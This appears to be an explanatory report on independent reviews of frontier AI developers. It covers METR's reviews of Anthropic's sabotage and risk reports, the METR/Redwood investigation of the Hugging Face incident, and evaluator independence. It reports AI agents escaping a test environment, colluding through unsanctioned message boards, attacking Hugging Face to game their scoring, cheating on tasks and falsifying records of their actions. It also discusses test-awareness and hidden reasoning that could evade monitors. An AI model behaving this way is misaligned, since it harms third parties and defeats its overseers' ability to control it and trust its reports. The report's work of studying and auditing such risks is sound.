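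| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, early versions, versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probability the model gives each possible next word | Detailed testing methods and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
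| AL3 | A full view of the model's internal activity | Full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

These levels describe what a company provides, whereas the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much an auditor still has to take on trust.

The word probabilities at AL2 help an evaluator measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose Heron gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions, and asks 1,000 times, still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An evaluator with the probabilities can calculate the one-in-a-thousand chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of each word in the answer. This works only if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

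Companies have often given outside reviewers less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also describe an evaluation in which OpenAI simply attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results.

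Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any that arise. They know of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3, which gives a full view of a model's internals, on a closed model. They relied on public information, so companies may have privately given evaluators more access than the paper describes. They also acknowledge that people can disagree about what the European code requires.

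### Two reports on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They presented the report as practice for duties the company might later have under its policy.

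From 20 August METR had an unredacted draft, Anthropic's internal review of it, and samples of data from the company's tests of the models' behaviour. METR's review lasted about ten weeks, and both sides revised their texts several times.

METR asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers to the checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's answers, but one interview is a weak check. If one in five suitable employees knew that an answer was false, METR would have an 80% chance of missing the problem after interviewing one of them at random, and about an 11% chance after interviewing ten.

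METR learned more by asking Anthropic for details about its answers. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Such pressure is dangerous because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and monitors rely on reading them. After METR's question, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, and METR might not have discovered it from the draft alone.

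METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could have bad goals and act on them by something like instinct, without writing out any suspicious reasoning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised the company's behaviour tests as tests. METR didn't think either possibility made Opus 4 very dangerous, partly because the model wasn't capable enough. One limit METR noted in its review was that it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

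The second sabotage review, of Claude Opus 4.6, was faster. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. METR saw the five passages Anthropic withheld from the public and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and made two major objections.

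One of METR's two major objections was that Anthropic's behaviour tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also thought the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour. When it measured how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

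Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had noticed.

METR (2026) also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a company decides whether to release a model.

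### A survey of sixteen employees

METR returned to the employee survey in its next review, which covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, because it couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic instead asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

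Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants, some results from its internal monitoring and an internal review. METR worked on its own review from 6 March to 27 April. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered every chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance of the model replacing a researcher would all have had to choose that answer, and the result would have looked like unanimous evidence of safety. The survey's introduction also told employees that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

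Five of the sixteen participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers, but later learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

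METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if that had been the only evidence. This verdict is more useful than a simple pass, because Anthropic couldn't safely use the same argument for a more capable model.

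Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but didn't know enough about biological weapons or cybersecurity to investigate it deeply. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had developed by the time METR finished.

A reviewer who works from a company's report starts with the questions the company chose. In early 2026, METR instead wrote its own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue, and all four companies took part. METR stated that, apart from gaps noted in the text, none of them had removed information important to its conclusions.

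### Biology, with and without the private data

SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, did a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic Risk Report, a field METR didn't feel qualified to judge. It had access to the non-public data behind Anthropic's conclusion and got answers to its questions, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. A SecureBio rule requires it to disclose which versions of a model it could test and to say publicly if its access was too limited to judge something.

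Anthropic disclosed no comparable review for Claude Mythos 5.1, although it let outsiders test a near-final version for other risks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* therefore relies on published evidence. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the specialists needed to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. But they note that the company's conclusion depended on the judgement of a few experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. They also estimate that in one test, on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. More resources might have raised the model's score.

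Anyone can find weaknesses like these by reading carefully, but finding out how much they matter requires private access. A reviewer with SecureBio's access could have asked Anthropic whether it had tried a larger budget and, if so, what had happened.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, outside reviewers had the different task of working out what had already gone wrong. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July.

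The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. This was a fair question, but also the one most likely to have an answer OpenAI would welcome. The investigators found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat.

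On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find attackers, but a poor one for learning what the other agents were doing or how typical the attackers were. In their first draft, the investigators raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the set and to run more experiments. In a second draft, they noted that the data was still incomplete.

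OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. The new material corrected some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, for instance, the investigators had thought that a word the agents often used referred to a project phase, but it was one agent's name.

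The investigators also checked how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts had small gaps.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale examples.

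About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. A pre-release evaluation could easily miss what hundreds of copies might do together, and it wouldn't normally cover the internal model, which OpenAI didn't intend to release.

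The investigators couldn't question the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's data themselves. They did much of their analysis using AI agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

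The agreed questions left out some of the most important issues. They did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent another incident, how training had produced agents that behaved like this, or the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May. METR had recently described what a deeper investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this included tools for searching the training data for similar incidents, and experiments that remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators could establish much of what the agents did, but they would have needed this kind of work to explain why.

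OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the arrangement. The private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the report.

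METR also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The investigators' admitted worry about deterring other developers applies to these edits too, and they added that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody could call the report independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. That goes too far, since the report contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI and the investigators disclosed what control the company had. But readers can't compare the published report with the earlier drafts, and a change of emphasis is harder to notice than a deleted passage.

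OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it wasn't part of their job. Agreement between the two reports therefore doesn't mean that METR and Redwood endorsed everything in OpenAI's account.

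### Where the reviews fall on the scale

The placements below are approximate because Charnock and colleagues designed their scale for tests of dangerous abilities rather than reviews of documents and incidents. The scale also doesn't measure access to staff, although METR made some of its best discoveries by asking staff questions.

| Work | What the company provided | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
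| METR's test of GPT-4 | Early versions of the model, without fine-tuning | AL1 at most |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | Answers to a checklist of assumptions | AL1 for information |
| METR's review of the 2025 pilot report | Unredacted report, internal review, samples of test data and answers from staff, over about ten weeks | Between AL2 and AL3 for information, AL3 for time |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review and written answers, over about three weeks | AL2 for information, below AL1 for time |
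| METR's review of the automated research section | Survey questions, internal review and some monitoring results, over about seven weeks | AL2 for information, AL3 for time |
| SecureBio's pilot review | The private data behind Anthropic's conclusion, and answers to questions | Up to AL3 for test results |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and use of Sol but not the main model, over six days on site | AL3 for transcripts, AL1 for Sol, below AL1 for time |

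The three reviews of Anthropic's reports involved little or no special access to the models. METR mostly relied on documents, answers from staff and its own tests. It could show that an argument was weak, but it often had to trust that Anthropic's test results were correct.

### What the reviews changed

The reviews changed what companies wrote. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review of the 2025 pilot report, but 3 and 9 in the final version, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of the others. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped another 2 significant and 6 minor issues. METR (2026) also published an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its claim about the sixteen employees. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis,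 but didn't specify how.

A company can satisfy a reviewer without making its model safer, by explaining its reasoning more clearly or dropping a claim it can't support. In all three of the METR reviews of Anthropic's reports described here, METR also agreed with the company about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". METR had warned in March that Anthropic's tests might be missing misbehaviour. The incidents apparently persuaded the company more than that warning did, although reviews are meant to find such problems before they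 cause an incident.

For the same August report, Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, write a review. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase, which is more than it gave METR for any of the three reviews.

METR (2026) spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, with substantial access to them, and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. This is firmer evidence that outsiders changed a safeguard than the reviews of Anthropic's written reports provide. Those reviews produced recommendations, such as extending one kind of monitoring from about 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

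None of these reviews is known to have changed a decision to release a model, and most came too late to do so. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were already in public use when METR reviewed Anthropic's reports about them, and the Hugging Face investigation began after the attack. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, but neither company is publicly known to have changed its plans as a result. A company that wanted a review to affect its decision could give the reviewer its risk report at least 20 business days before the planned release, and publish its response along with the review.

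The closest thing to an exception is METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August report. METR published it on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold, and in the same month it postponed training its next model. METR may have influenced either decision, but Anthropic gave other reasons for both and hasn't published what it was planning before it read METR's draft.

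## Who chooses, pays and can restrict the reviewers

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at Anthropic's request and investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's. Either company could have asked someone else, or nobody. A reviewer chosen by the developer can still be blunt, as METR was about Anthropic's survey of its employees. But a developer can soften a review without changing its conclusions. It can pick a reviewer it expects to be friendly, pay that reviewer, withhold awkward files, cut passages from the report, hire the reviewer's staff afterwards, or make its own employees nervous about talking. An arrangement that prevents one of these can still allow the others.

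### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on several of these points, but only for outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic must commission a review if both the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and the report's public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that someone who reads only that version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree.

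The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic alone decides whether the first condition is met, and it concluded in November that it had crossed the threshold. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, could therefore be the first to require a review. But Anthropic based its November conclusion partly on what it expected from future models, so it might still avoid a review by arguing that no model in the next report qualifies.

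Under the second condition, a company that redacts nothing important doesn't need a reviewer, presumably because the public can then judge the argument for itself. However, readers of a complete report still can't tell whether its test results are right, and METR found mistakes in Anthropic's answers by asking staff about them. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's plans for models at this threshold include review by a "disinterested" outside party, with no mention of redactions, but a footnote says those plans only summarise other sections and add no separate commitments.

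The Trust only approves the reviewer Anthropic chooses, so it can reject one it considers too lenient but can't appoint another itself. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also have incentives to be candid. For example, Anthropic says they shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that wording wouldn't rule out a firm that gets 90% of its income from AI developers.

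The conflict-of-interest rules are more exact. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. The ban on housemates suggests that Anthropic knows how small this field is. The rules allow friendships, previous jobs at Anthropic and hopes of a future job there, and a stricter rule might leave hardly anyone qualified.

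Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. METR took about ten weeks to review the 2025 pilot report and about seven to review the section on automated research, so 30 days would be short for work of that depth. The chief executive and the officer may also have made their decision before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later.

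The policy gives reviewers broad access. Anthropic can withhold information from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the information is sensitive or might leak. A reviewer could therefore see more than most Anthropic employees. But Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers by subject, in which case no outsider has to read the whole argument. If the biology chapter relied on a claim about monitoring in another chapter, each reviewer might assume that the other had checked it.

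Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Without disclosing the redacted material, they also assess how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons are good, whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing bears on the reviewer's disagreements. METR (2025) had already done something similar for the pilot report, and found the redactions justified on balance.

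### Three tiers of evaluator

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a broader system in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Reuters described the system as having three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
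|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six people have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

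The evaluators' open letter of September would have exempted only data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture because the evaluators may work for its competitors too, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It says it will generally try to share these details when they really matter, after an internal check. This exception could be important because a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning it writes down for reviewers to read.

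The rest of METR can't see the team's work, not even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six team members from asking most of their colleagues for a second opinion. They will spend their days among the staff they are assessing, and even scrupulous evaluators might gradually adopt the staff's views.

In a short public statement about the arrangement, METR promised that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

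SecureBio is in the first tier. It did a pilot review of the previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards. A trial period is a normal way to start working with someone, but it makes SecureBio's prospects depend on a company whose work it is criticising. SecureBio's rule about publicly disclosing inadequate access is also hard to guarantee when Anthropic approves the text.

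These terms are weaker than those in Anthropic's policy, which lets reviewers publish without approval. If the next Risk Report requires a review, Anthropic will have to give SecureBio more freedom or find another biology reviewer who has it.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty was to run model evaluations and adversarial tests and assess whether models behave as intended, but the two companies hadn't yet settled what it could see or how it would report. Anthropic and Accenture have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

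Anthropic requires that evaluators own no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets that standard because it is so large. It would have more trouble with the evaluators' letter, whose signatories rule out anyone who does other significant business with the developer. Their rule is better because it also covers firms like Arthur Andersen, which didn't depend on Enron for its survival but had consulting fees to lose.

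### The argument over who controls the text

Despite their public promises of editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two anonymous people quoted in a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it routinely redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

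Neither reply really contradicts the anonymous account. Anthropic's tiers, announced days later, include a right of approval over its newer partners. OpenAI doesn't need a veto over the whole text if it decides which passages are confidential. Reuters also saw a contract like those labs already use with some evaluation firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in many contracts, but in a safety review the definition of "confidential" can determine whether the public learns about a danger.

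The companies say they worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators while they work, which would make it much harder to hold the private staff interviews METR wants. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time, which would protect secrets but quickly use up the small supply of evaluators.

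Developers have some reason to worry about sharing confidential information with evaluators. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive. Both incidents involved outsiders, but a developer deciding what to share also has to consider the risk of a disloyal evaluator.

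Some redactions are easy to defend. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, OpenAI redacted some of the findings. An unrepaired weakness in a monitor is useful to an attacker, and possibly to a misbehaving agent that reads the report.

Redactions of training methods or the pace of research are harder to judge, because the company may be protecting its lead, the public or both. Anthropic lets METR say publicly that a redaction was unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Readers would then know that something important was missing, though not what, and the embarrassment this would cause gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly. But nobody can overrule the company. An arbitrator whom both sides had accepted beforehand, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, could read the disputed passage and decide. Neither company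 has publicly offered such an arrangement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A contract's terms matter less if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The researchers and the company disagree about why.

The background is a dispute about model architecture. The three had helped write a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal at that time for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni co-wrote a similar one inside OpenAI.

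On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused. Within weeks the company was investigating a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

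Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, on which Greenblatt worked. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

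Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He did send Greenblatt his proposal, but says he had removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Wang says OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

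OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in public. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox wasn't a problem in itself. The company has repeatedly denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' letter to its safety leadership, including continued work with outside researchers.

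Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company looking for a leak would naturally look at staff who exchange disappearing messages with an outside expert on the leaked subject, even if it welcomed their criticism. Korbak replies that people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages basic security practice. On the other hand, a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could probably find some policy breach by anyone who talks to outsiders all day under unclear rules. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and may protect the researchers too, but it means nobody can check its account.

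The dispute can affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but at least some employees have probably become more careful. OpenAI had already dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

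One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR had wanted. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may not have known the facts. It was also about to need OpenAI's cooperation, which made it awkward to defend an employee who had helped it.

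Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can interact with auditors, which seems an easy improvement whatever happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues, with a few listed exceptions, is one such rule. But it wouldn't have settled this dispute, because OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about architecture. An Anthropic employee would also need permission to describe a new design to METR, even if they thought it was hiding a model's reasoning.

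In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report a possible breach of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. It could explicitly extend the protection from retaliation to anything an employee tells an embedded evaluator in good faith.

### Donations, fees and free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at frontier AI companies. This addresses Holden Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's employees might become major donors to the nonprofits that review the company. METR could have to turn down a lot of money once Anthropic has sold shares to the public and many of its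 staff are rich. The rule on METR's donor page is about employees, although an investor in a developer might have much the same interest in a favorable review.

Some donors give to METR because they fear losing control of AI, and they might prefer alarming results. There is little sign that this has influenced METR, which agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Anthropic's models was very low. The $71 million METR raised in 2026 also makes it easier for METR to disappoint any single donor.

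METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". This is unavoidable when METR is testing an unreleased model that it couldn't buy. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy that an annoyed developer could withdraw. METR discloses this. It could also publish the value of the tokens each company provides, or pay the normal price for whatever isn't part of a test.

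Apollo Research, which will also work inside OpenAI, generally charges its clients the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and more established industries, until the field is mature enough for other arrangements to look promising. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on its findings, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

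Fees let the supply of evaluators grow with demand, which donations may not do, but they also give evaluators a reason to avoid harsh reports that could lose them future contracts. If an evaluator earns $1 million a year from Heron's developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work from 10% to 50%, being harsh would cost it $400,000 on average, even though the fee for the current report is fixed. METR has no such fee to lose, but it weighs the risk of losing access in a similar way, as it more or less admitted after the Hugging Face investigation.

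People move between developers and evaluators, which complicates all of these models. METR's founder used to work for developers, and Karnofsky helped METR before he joined Anthropic. People who have worked for developers know where to look for problems, so banning them from reviewing would do more harm than good. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now. The conflict rules in Anthropic's policy do not prevent it from hiring a reviewer the day after the review comes out. A promise by developers not to recruit embedded evaluators for a year would help, but it would also make the job less attractive in a field that already struggles to find people.

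### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their inspectors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

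The researchers assigned those plants an auditor at random instead of letting them pick one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff also went back to some of the plants to repeat the measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The other plants carried on as before.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% actually did, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

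The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58% of plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much any single change contributed.

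AI reviewers currently work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, because the developer chooses them. This doesn't mean they are lying. METR publishes its reasoning and disagreements under its own name, whereas a Gujarati auditor filed a form with an official. But most of the auditors in Gujarat were probably ordinary professionals who knew what their clients wanted, so the experiment is a reason not to rely on reviewers' character.

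Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing power, and the fund would pay the evaluators. Free tokens and access would also have to go through the fund, or developers could still use them to reward reviewers they liked.

Random assignment is much harder because there are so few qualified evaluators. METR has said that it doesn't know enough to judge biological risks in depth, so a draw for Heron's biology review might have only two or three names in it. Evaluators would soon be assigned to the same developer again, and a developer could still be slow to answer questions from a reviewer it disliked. If developers also insisted that nobody be embedded in two companies at once, the six signatories of the White House accord would need six separate teams, each good enough to examine a frontier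 developer. It would be more realistic to let somebody other than the company pick the reviewer. Anthropic's Trust, for example, could nominate reviewers as well as approve them.

Random selection could be useful within a review, though, where it doesn't require more evaluators. In 2025 METR interviewed an employee who had volunteered, but it could instead draw names at random from the staff list. It could also choose which transcripts to read, rather than starting with a set the company selected, as it had to on its first visit to OpenAI.

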